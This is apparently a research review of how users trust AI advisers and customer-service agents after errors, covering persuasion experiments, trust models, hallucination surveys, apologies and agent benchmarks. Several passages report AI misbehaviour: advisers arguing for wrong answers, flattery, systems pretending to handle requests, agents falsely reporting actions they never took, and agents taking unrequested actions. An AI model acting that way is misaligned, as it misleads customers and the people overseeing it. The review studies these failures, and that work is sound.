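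In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. For example, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). They got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

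Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

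| Experiment and participants | Type of advice | Feedback | Switched, if adviser had always been right | Right half of the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students, divided among four formats | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| | AI conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
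| | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: adults in the United States, 263 final decisions | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated the share of people who would switch answers by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the original answer. Average confidence in the first experiment was 21 per cent, so the estimate was about 40 per cent (0.79/2). With feedback, people followed the adviser less if it had a bad record, but 61 per cent still switched after seeing it fail four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how often people followed it.

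The last question in the third experiment was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67 per cent followed an adviser that had been right before and 21 per cent followed one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without feedback, then, four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong did not make people measurably more wary of it.

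The 67 per cent figure isn't a success for the participants either, because everyone who switched in this experiment gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Participants had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser had been, but this didn't help them recognise that this particular argument was false. An occasional error by an adviser with a good record can therefore do more damage than one by an adviser with a bad record.

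The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human adviser in 65 per cent. A good record made the AI more persuasive but made no significant difference for human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often lacked the knowledge to explain even a correct answer well, so their explanations undid the benefit of having been right.

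### What a conversation reveals

The participants could sometimes tell when an argument was false. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which also concerned questions they felt sure about, those without feedback switched to the adviser's answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. With one-line hints, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. Discussion therefore seems to favour true answers somewhat, perhaps because it exposes weak reasoning.

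That advantage depends on what the user already believes. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth made an AI adviser only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when participants were 50 per cent confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90 per cent confident. Most of the 17-point advantage came from confident participants who were right and so resisted false arguments. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. The questions were tricky by design, so this error rate is probably higher than in everyday life.

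Noticing a false claim also did not make people doubt the adviser. Without feedback, participants who had resisted wrong answers in the early conversations were just as easy to persuade in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Participants' ratings of an adviser sometimes reflected its errors better than their decisions to follow its advice did. In the second experiment, without feedback, they estimated how often each adviser had been wrong on a scale of one to seven. They gave 3.0 to the adviser that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was never right, yet followed both equally often. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still took its advice. Researchers who measured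 only trust ratings would have missed much of this reliance.

Pressing the AI for reasons was a weak test of whether its answer was right. It backed down in 8 per cent of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and once in 1,467 conversations where it defended a right one. The AI was therefore almost certainly wrong when it backed down, but most of the time it was wrong, it did not back down. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth used the newer GPT-5, which did not back down in any of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had also removed the questions that most often led the AI to back down.

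Flattery may also have misled participants. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

The results come from an artificial setting. Participants lost nothing by being wrong, and researchers chose quiz questions on which people tend to have weak intuitions. The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the result without feedback comes only from students. The researchers also instructed the AI to argue for wrong answers, and accidental errors might be easier or harder to spot. Participants had only five short conversations,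 while regular users may have hundreds.

Customers usually get some feedback on an assistant's errors, but not immediately. If an assistant falsely tells a customer that it has booked a courier for Friday, she will learn that something is wrong when nobody comes. By then the conversation is over, and she may well blame the courier.

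## How noticed errors change trust

If a customer blames the assistant for a courier that never came, her explanation of the mistake determines what she doubts next. She might decide that the program can't make bookings, that it doesn't tell the truth, or that the shop doesn't care whether customers get their parcels.

### Ability, honesty and goodwill

Those explanations match the three judgments that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) identifies as the basis of people's trust in one another. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a company may trust an analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Integrity, roughly honesty, means keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. People judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words and whether their past conduct has been consistent. Benevolence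 is wanting to do the other person good for reasons other than profit.

Mayer and colleagues argue that a lack of any one of these can undermine trust. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that won't encourage anyone to bring it.

They also separate trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, from the behaviour that may follow it. Whether a person takes a risk also depends on how large the risk seems, and people often cooperate without trust because they have no alternative. For example, a customer may use a shop's chatbot only because the shop has no phone line.

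This account concerned people at work, but Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adapted it to machines such as autopilots and factory control systems. Machines have no intentions, so Lee and See describe the grounds for trust as performance (how well the machine does its job), process (whether it works in a suitable way) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). On this view, any goodwill in a customer-service chat belongs to the shop. Maria could think the assistant competent and still suspect that the shop set it up to discourage refunds.

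Lee and See argue that people's reliance on automation depends on trust, but also on time pressure, effort and confidence in their own skill. The goal is calibration, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their automated navigation system too much. It malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

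Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Trust also has specificity, which is how closely it follows particular functions or moments. After the courier failed to arrive, a customer whose trust was specific would stop relying on the assistant for bookings but might still ask it where her parcel is.

### Which judgment each error damages

When Maria's assistant asks for her order number again, it seems inattentive. She might see this as a lack of goodwill in a human clerk, but in a program it looks more like a lack of ability. She may also think that a shop that cared would have fixed the problem. The repeated question gives her little reason to doubt the assistant's honesty, because a question contains no claim that could be false.

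A contradiction can suggest either incompetence or insincerity. Maria will doubt the assistant's ability if she thinks it lost track of the delivery charge, but she will doubt the shop's honesty if she thinks it used free delivery as bait. She is probably more likely to suspect dishonesty when the mistake benefits the shop, as when a £6 charge appears after she has accepted the replacement. A charge that disappears just looks like a mix-up. Mayer and colleagues cite early research on persuasion in which people considered speakers less trustworthy if they had something to gain by lying.

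An invented fact casts doubt on more of the assistant's other statements than a repetition or contradiction does. When Maria learns that the five-year guarantee doesn't exist, she also learns that the assistant can word a false statement exactly like a true one. She is now less certain of everything else it told her that she hasn't checked, such as the rule about returning the old kettle.

Few researchers have tested this reasoning on dialogue generators. The closest evidence comes from older voice assistants. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 real failures from users. They then asked 268 other people to imagine twelve kinds of failure and, after each, rate the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 100.

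| What went wrong | Example | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It went on listening after the request had ended | The user gave up and turned off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| It did not respond when called | The user asked for a timer and got silence | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| It gave wrong information | It said a restaurant was open until 1 a.m., but it closed at 11:30 p.m. | 44.0 | 54.3 |
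| It misread an ambiguous request | Asked how old the fighter Johnny Walker was, it said when the whisky company was founded | 62.6 | 67.9 |

The first two failures waste the user's time, as re-asking does, and received the lowest scores for both ability and benevolence. Wrong information received the lowest integrity score, 53.6, compared with 61.8 when the assistant did not respond. Users were most forgiving when their request was ambiguous, and they tended to blame themselves in those cases.

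This pattern fits the reasoning above only loosely. Baughan and colleagues measured integrity by asking whether the assistant would avoid harming its users, which isn't the same as honesty. Participants also rated the assistants only just after a failure, so the scores show which failures damaged trust more, but not how far it fell.

### How much one error should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark for how far trust ought to fall. Suppose Maria is 90 per cent sure that the assistant is reliable. Suppose also that reliable assistants make errors in 2 per cent of their replies and unreliable ones in 30 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. When she notices one error, the probability that the assistant is reliable becomes

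(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.048 = 0.375

A single error therefore cuts Maria's confidence that the assistant is reliable from 90 to about 38 per cent. Correct replies restore it slowly, because even an unreliable assistant gets 70 per cent of its replies right. The odds that the assistant is reliable are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't. The error divides these odds by 15, while each correct reply multiplies them by only 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. After the error the odds are 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. Five correct replies raise them to 0.6 × 1.4⁵ = 3.2, a probability of about 76 per cent. Maria would need eight correct replies to get back to roughly 90 per cent.

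How far her confidence falls depends on how many errors she expected. If she thought that even reliable assistants made errors in 10 per cent of their replies, one error would reduce her confidence only to 75 per cent. People who already know that chatbots invent facts can therefore reasonably lose little trust when they see one do it.

The recovery also depends on Maria being able to tell when a reply is correct. Suppose she notices only one error in five, whichever kind of assistant she has. A noticed error still divides the odds by 15, but a reply that seems correct is now weak evidence, because an unreliable assistant would produce one 94 per cent of the time. Five such replies should raise her confidence from 38 to only 44 per cent, but if she assumed they were all correct, it would rise to 76 per cent without good reason.

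The same example shows how behaviour can recover before trust does. Suppose checking a reply takes Maria 5 minutes and always reveals any error, while acting on a wrong reply wastes 50 minutes. Checking saves her time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 5/50, or 10 per cent.

| Point in the conversation | Confidence that the assistant is reliable | Chance that the next reply is wrong | Worth checking? |
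|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 90% | 4.8% | No |
| After the error | 38% | 19.5% | Yes |
| After five correct replies | 76% | 8.6% | No |

At the end, Maria behaves exactly as she did at the start, though she trusts the assistant less. An observer who saw only her behaviour would think her trust had fully recovered. If acting on a wrong reply wasted 500 minutes of her time, she would check every reply, even before the first error, and the same observer might think she had never trusted the assistant.

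### Where people depart from the calculation

Real users don't keep track of error rates. Lee and See accept that a calculation like this can show how much trust is appropriate, but they argue that it overstates people's capacity to reason and leaves out emotion. Feeling betrayed or reassured influences which information people notice next. People also rely on rules of thumb and hearsay. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

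People also differ in how they respond to the same evidence. Lee and See review several studies of automation in which some people's trust changed substantially with the machine's capability while other people's hardly changed. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make someone careless. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with low scores.

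Some apparent departures from Bayes' rule are close to what it predicts. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advisers from the start and relied on them less after seeing errors, but did not rely on them more as the advisers proved right. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident in an adviser has little room to become more confident. In Maria's example, one correct reply would raise her confidence only to 93 per cent.

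Another result is harder to reconcile with the rule. When Jones and colleagues gave participants the right answer after each conversation, 21 per cent still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. With the rates in the example, four errors in a row would reduce Maria's confidence to almost zero. The adviser's argument may have convinced these participants, since people can judge an argument separately from the record of whoever makes it. But the questions had only two options, so they could have answered correctly by choosing the one the adviser didn't recommend.

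*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others in which people abandoned simple forecasting tools after seeing them make mistakes, and judged the tools more harshly than they would have judged a human adviser. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Other studies have found that people prefer algorithms to human judgment, so there is no general rule that users forgive machines less than people.

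### What people will pay after seeing errors

Anthis and colleagues used money to measure reliance. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants predicted each result, earning 10 cents each time they were right, and then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if the diagram succeeded. For each task, the program drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. Because the bid determined whether they paid but not how much, they had a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them. Someone indifferent to risk who bid 25 cents must have thought success at least 50 per cent likely.

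| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success that the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors reduced the bids, but not by much. When the success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points, the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution.

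Part of the gap may exist because participants had to write their own descriptions and expected to do worse than the demonstration, and because many people dislike gambling. But if they had simply expected to succeed 60 per cent as often as in the demonstration, the bids would have been $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. The actual bids fell half as much. Participants may have combined the ten attempts with their existing beliefs about AI, which would be reasonable because ten attempts are a small sample.

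Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage than errors on hard ones. Someone who sees a tool fail to connect three boxes might wonder what else it can't do. Bids to use the AI averaged $0.23 after errors on the simplest diagrams and $0.25 after errors on the most complex, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy tasks did, however, do more to lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy tasks.

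These results give no strong reason to think that an error on something anyone finds easy, such as asking for an order number that is already on the screen, would reduce reliance more than an error on something hard, such as getting a detail of an obscure law wrong. The comparison is imperfect because participants watched the tool fail at drawing diagrams for somebody else and lost nothing themselves.

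### What people say after hallucinations

Surveys can cover real experience over a longer period, but they depend on what people remember and choose to report. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, published in December 2025, draws on a survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, from the previous winter. Among those who used language models, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor loss and 31 per cent a significant one.

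Some of the 49 per cent may have had no invented facts to forgive, because nearly a third of respondents hadn't noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had. Others had been sceptical from the start, and 82 per cent already knew that language models hallucinate. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of all users forgive invented facts.

The figure for significant losses may partly reflect the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination that apparently reduced some respondents' trust. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. People can therefore lose trust when they are told about errors, even if they have not noticed any themselves. Other respondents said their trust declined gradually as they encountered more errors.

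People who lost trust in language models usually kept using them. Only two respondents reported using them less as a supporting tool. Another said, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less". More often, people changed how they used the answers. Some 38 per cent said they always verified them, 51 per cent did so selectively and 11 per cent never did.

Respondents probably check less than they report. The study cites a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Some of the study's own respondents claimed to check everything but admitted elsewhere to accepting the model's summaries uncritically.

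A quarter of respondents said that their checking depended on what was at stake. One reported 100 per cent trust when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be right. This person seems to have been describing willingness to act on an answer, which is closer to reliance than to trust, because a chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the question is important. Answers to a survey question about "trust" can easily reflect both.

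The participants in the voice-assistant survey made similar distinctions. After reading about failures, they rated their trust in the assistant to play a song at 3.29 out of 5, to text a colleague at 2.34 and to transfer money at 1.56. Many would presumably have been reluctant to let it transfer money even if they hadn't read about any failures.

People's behaviour towards a system can also stay the same when their opinion of it falls. Baughan and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot moved erratically and responded wrongly to commands. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but were no less likely to do what it asked.

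### Apologies, explanations and corrections

After an error, a system can apologise, explain the cause, correct the mistake, or do all of these. These responses affect different judgments. An apology may signal goodwill, but it is not evidence that the system will make fewer errors. A correction fixes one statement, while an explanation can limit the damage to trust if it shows that the cause was specific to one situation.

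Research on robots supports part of this distinction. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) cites findings that people liked robots better when the robots apologised, but thought them more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. The same review reports that an apology with an acknowledgment and an explanation built more trust than compensation alone, though compensation could satisfy people more immediately.

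Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot: a rote "I'm sorry", an explanatory apology that added the cause of the error, and an empathic one that acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused. The 162 participants read short conversations in which a user called Alice noticed a chatbot's error. In one, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong because of a time-zone mix-up. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted to be an engineer. Participants saw the apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

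Participants preferred the explanatory apology for the wrong time and the empathic one for the biased career advice. For the invented article, none of the differences in preference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The content of the explanations may be part of the reason. The chatbot attributed the wrong time to a time-zone mix-up, which need not affect its other answers. It explained the invented article by saying that it generates replies from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is true of all its replies. A user who understood this would have more reason to doubt the next citation.

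Participants' reasons also show why no single apology style suits everyone. In about half of the comments favouring explanatory apologies, participants praised the explanation, while in 61 per cent of those favouring rote apologies, they praised the brevity. When participants rejected an explanatory apology, 19 per cent complained of unnecessary information and 12 per cent thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting blame.

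The study also found that participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article. In their comments, 17.5 per cent expressed distrust after the invented article and 9.2 per cent after the wrong time. Ratings of how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between the errors. This fits the idea that an invented fact makes people doubt later statements even when it doesn't make them want to stop using the chatbot. But each type of error appeared in only one story, so the difference in trust could come from the stories. For instance, a researcher who cites a fake article risks more embarrassment than a diner who arrives at the wrong time.

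The experiment can't show how much trust an apology restores. Participants judged apologies to an imaginary user and never had to decide whether to rely on the chatbot again. Every version included an apology and a successful correction, so the experiment didn't test a chatbot that corrected itself without apologising, or one that apologised and got it wrong again.

Real chatbots can also fail when they try to repair an error. A dialogue generator produces an explanation the same way it produces any other reply, so the cause it gives may also be invented. It may also apologise for something that was right, for example by abandoning a correct answer because the user objected. Baughan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Cuadra and others in which voice assistants made a much better impression when they corrected their own mistakes, but could make a worse one when they corrected themselves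 and nothing was wrong.

Users also rebuild trust without any help from the system. Several of the 12 people whom Baughan and colleagues interviewed stopped using their voice assistant for a task after it failed, kept using it for simple tasks such as playing music, and later tried the original task again. One participant who had trouble with contact names dialled by hand for a while before trying the assistant again. This is a sensible way to collect evidence when errors are obvious, since anyone can hear whether the right song is playing. It works less well for a chatbot that invents facts. A user who returns to the chatbot for easy questions will see many correct answers, but these are poor evidence of how it handles obscure questions, where invented facts are more likely and harder to notice.

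## Errors in customer service

Customers contact a shop because they want something done, so how much harm an error does depends partly on at which step of the request it happens. Suppose Maria wants a courier to collect her faulty kettle for a refund. The assistant has to find her order, agree on a date with her, tell her the shop's rules and book the courier.

| Step | Error | Effect on the request | When Maria finds out |
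|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the order | The assistant asks for the order number twice | A short delay, unless she gives up | Immediately |
| Agreeing a date | She chose Saturday, but a later message says Thursday | The courier may come while she is out | Immediately, if she remembers what she chose |
| Explaining the rules | The assistant says she doesn't need the original box, but the shop requires it | The shop refuses the refund | After she has sent the kettle back |
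| Booking the courier | The assistant reports a booking it never made | Nobody comes | On Saturday |

Maria can deal with the repeated question in a few seconds. The changed date is more troublesome because the assistant may have sent the courier the wrong day, or sent the right day and put the wrong one in its message. The chat can still end pleasantly after the last two errors, so a rating given at that point would not reflect them.

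### Test conversations with a booking system

For *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had 20 employees of a technology company chat with GALAXY, a neural system for booking restaurants and hotels. Half received goals that the system could meet, and the other half received goals that included one or two requests its database didn't cover. The researchers planned five conversations per person and collected 99 in all.

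Participants reported no problems in 24 of the 50 conversations where the goals matched the database, but in only 4 of the 49 where the goals went beyond it. The researchers then labelled the faulty replies.

| Error | Goals within the database | Goals beyond the database |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Contradicting an earlier reply | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
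| Awkward or ungrammatical wording | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Kim and colleagues report that repetition often annoyed people so much that they quit. In one conversation, the system asked for the day and the number of people, and the user answered "Tomorrow. 2 people." The system announced a table for two on Tuesday at 11:45 and then asked what day the user would like to dine. The user replied, "You already said Tuesday! Thank you for your help." The user could not tell whether the table was booked, since a system that had booked it would not need to ask for the day.

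Wallis (2021), in *Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)*, draws on conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to one another, to explain how people react to replies. They barely notice a reply they expected. When a reply is unexpected, they work hard to find a reason for it, and if they can't find one, they feel entitled to punish the speaker. This explanation fits a system that asks a question the user has just answered, because it is hard to think of a good reason for doing so.

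The study does not show how many people left because of repetition, though. Irrelevant replies were more than three times as common, and the researchers had told participants to repeat a request up to twice if the system got it wrong, which may have affected when they gave up. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded 15 older people using Amazon's Alexa at home for four weeks. The participants' attempts to correct an error often led to more errors because they typically didn't address the original misunderstanding.

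### Pretending to know or to act

Kim and colleagues call it "pretending" when a system claims to handle a request it can't handle or answers a question it can't check. One user asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly. The system said "Yes it is" and offered to book a table, although its database contained nothing about pets. Such replies were about ten times as common when users' goals went beyond the database (23.6 against 2.4 per cent).

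Kim and colleagues blame the training conversations, in which the people playing customers had instructions that matched the database. The system therefore had little chance to learn how to handle any other request. It also chose from a fixed list of actions, such as informing, requesting and recommending, which left little room for unusual requests. GPT-4-turbo, a larger model, also gave an untrustworthy answer when the researchers gave it a similar setup and the same question about pets. They conclude that the remedy depends largely on what the designers allow the system to do.

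Participants complained about most of the other errors but never about the system pretending. The feedback form had boxes for repetition, irrelevance, contradiction and awkward wording but none for false statements, although it had space for other comments. More importantly, participants had no real dog or booking, whereas an actual customer would discover the error on arriving at the restaurant.

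GALAXY is now an old system, and 20 people from one company are a small sample, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The contrast between the two kinds of goal is more useful, because a company that tests its assistant only on requests the assistant was built to handle will miss most cases of pretending.

### Actions that never happened

Many current service systems are agents, language models that can issue commands to other software. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied users' reports of agents failing, and in 679 of them (10.3 per cent) the agent had given a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. The reports cover more than customer service, and they leave out false accounts that users never noticed.

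One false report can lead to others. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button during a travel booking and then falsely claimed to see a message confirming the payment. It then created calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen either, so the user's calendar showed a trip that might not have been booked.

*HINTBench* (2026), a test of risky behaviour by agents, treats an action and the report of it as separate steps. If an agent tells a customer that it has submitted an order that is still a draft, the false report counts as a separate error. Testers can detect such errors by comparing what the agent said with what it did. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) do this for a voice agent at a fictional bank. The agent fails if it claims to have changed a customer's card without updating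 the database.

Software safeguards around a model prevent only some errors. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), an agent answers the billing line of a fictional utility company. The software blocks access to an account until the caller passes an identity check, so the agent can't look up a stranger's balance, but nothing prevents the model from inventing one. The test also checks that the agent doesn't record a payment when the caller has only promised to pay later.

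Customers sometimes give an agent false information. In one task from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation and says that she has only one, but the booking system shows two. In tasks of this kind, agents went ahead 78 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when the user didn't say how many reservations there were.

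A false claim from the user can also make agents more careful. When a user asked an agent to deactivate an employee's account and said that the employee had no projects, although the system showed one, agents went ahead in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent without the claim. The claim may have helped because it showed that the user cared whether the employee had projects. But an agent that cancels one of two flights is guessing, and customers may not learn of the guess. In a further test, where agents could undo their actions, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in half of those cases or fewer.

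### How often current agents complete a request

The best-known tests of service agents are the τ-bench family, from the company Sierra. In the original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records as long as it follows company rules. An agent passes a task if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain all the required information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

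This scoring fails an agent that reports a booking it never made, because the database hasn't changed. But an agent can pass even if it asks for the order number three times. It can also pass if it invents a five-year guarantee, provided that it gives the required details and the simulated customer doesn't act on the guarantee.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task k times in a row. If it completes a task with probability p on each try, pass^k for that task is pᵏ, and the score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50 per cent chance on every task. Both score 50 per cent on a single try, but over four tries the first still scores 50 per cent and the second scores about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks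 on one try, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks eight times in a row.

Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published scores, shows near-perfect results on technical support for phone customers. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a lower score for airline bookings. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* added a harder test based on customer support at a bank. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has newer scores for that test, as of December 2026.

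| Test | Agent | One try | Four in a row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | – | LLM Stats |
| Airline, corrected tasks | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | – | Princeton HAL |
| Banking, at launch | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | Sierra |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | Sierra |
| Banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – | Artificial Analysis |

The banking tasks are harder because the rules are spread over 698 documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten commands. At launch, even agents that received the right documents directly completed only about 40 per cent of the tasks. Some agents did everything the customer wanted and then took an action the customer had not requested, such as filing a fraud dispute after a request for a new card.

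The scores over four tries are low, but much higher than they would be if every task were equally hard. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4 per cent chance on every task, it would succeed on all four tries only 2 per cent of the time (0.374⁴). It managed 20.6 per cent, so it must complete some tasks fairly reliably and fail others almost every time. A bank could find out which requests its agent handles well and send the rest to people.

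These tests have had their own problems. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a new model, notes that the airline test contained wrong reference answers, and the model's developers used a corrected version. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for real customers. They could differ in patience, for example. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, instructs a simulated customer to become less responsive when replies are generic or repetitive. An agent that repeats itself therefore gets fewer of the details it needs. But the designers built that reaction in, so it isn't evidence of how real customers behave.

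### Satisfaction when the request fails

Even a good agent will sometimes fail, for instance because the item a customer wants is out of stock. Wallis tested whether the way a system fails affects satisfaction. Students phoned an automated service to get a staff member's number. Wallis compared two systems and fixed the success rate of both at 20 per cent, so four of the five scenarios ended without the number. Both systems gave the same information, but one also described what it was doing to help, an idea taken from human staff, who often describe their efforts when they can't deliver.

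The system that talked about its efforts scored better on a standard user experience questionnaire. The evidence is thin because this was a trial run for a planned larger experiment, and Wallis admits that no sensible person would design a study with so small a sample. Wallis reports a statistically significant difference but misinterprets it as a one in twenty chance that a repeat would turn out differently.

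If the effect is real, companies have a reason to make their assistants tell customers what they did to help. But a dialogue generator can also describe efforts it never made, and the customer may be just as pleased.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a service system on both satisfaction and success. For each message from a simulated customer, the system produced several replies. The simulated customer's reaction to each scored +1 if it was positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative, and the reward for a reply was

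(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two replies annoy the customer and a third gets a neutral reaction, the third receives a reward of about +1.41 because it is better than the other two. A separate reward depended on whether the system completed the task. Overall, training on emotion improved task success and users' ratings, but had mixed effects on how accurately the replies conveyed information. Pleasing customers and informing them accurately are partly separate skills, so a company that tracks only satisfaction could miss a loss of accuracy.

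### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

Customers who complain are often angry before the chat begins. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied how these customers react to chatbots with a name and a face. They began with 461,689 real chats from 2016 and 2017, supplied by a mobile phone company in one European country. Customers had rated only 7.5 per cent of the chats, giving them an average of 2.16 stars out of five.

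The researchers measured anger by the share of angry words in a customer's messages. To measure how much customers treated the chatbot like a person, they counted how often customers called it by its name. Customers who used the name more gave lower ratings if they had also used angry words, but the name made no significant difference to the other customers' ratings. A further check suggested that some of the anger arose during the chat and was related to its length and to how consistently the chatbot understood the customer, so errors may make some customers angry.

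Four experiments tested cause and effect. Participants imagined they needed to exchange a broken camera or had questions before buying a camera. They chatted with either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had an avatar in most versions. The table shows the results for participants whose story included extra annoyances, such as being passed from one representative to another.

| Measure | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
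|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chat, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy from it, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

In all three cases, the chat ended without a clear solution. When the chatbot answered every question, its appearance did not significantly affect people's opinion of the company.

Crolic and colleagues argue that a humanlike chatbot raises expectations that it then fails to meet. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, than of the plain one (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two about equally helpful. A warning not to "get your hopes too high" removed the harm. However, angry and non-angry participants both expected more of Jamie, and the statistical test of whether those expectations mattered more for angry people was inconclusive.

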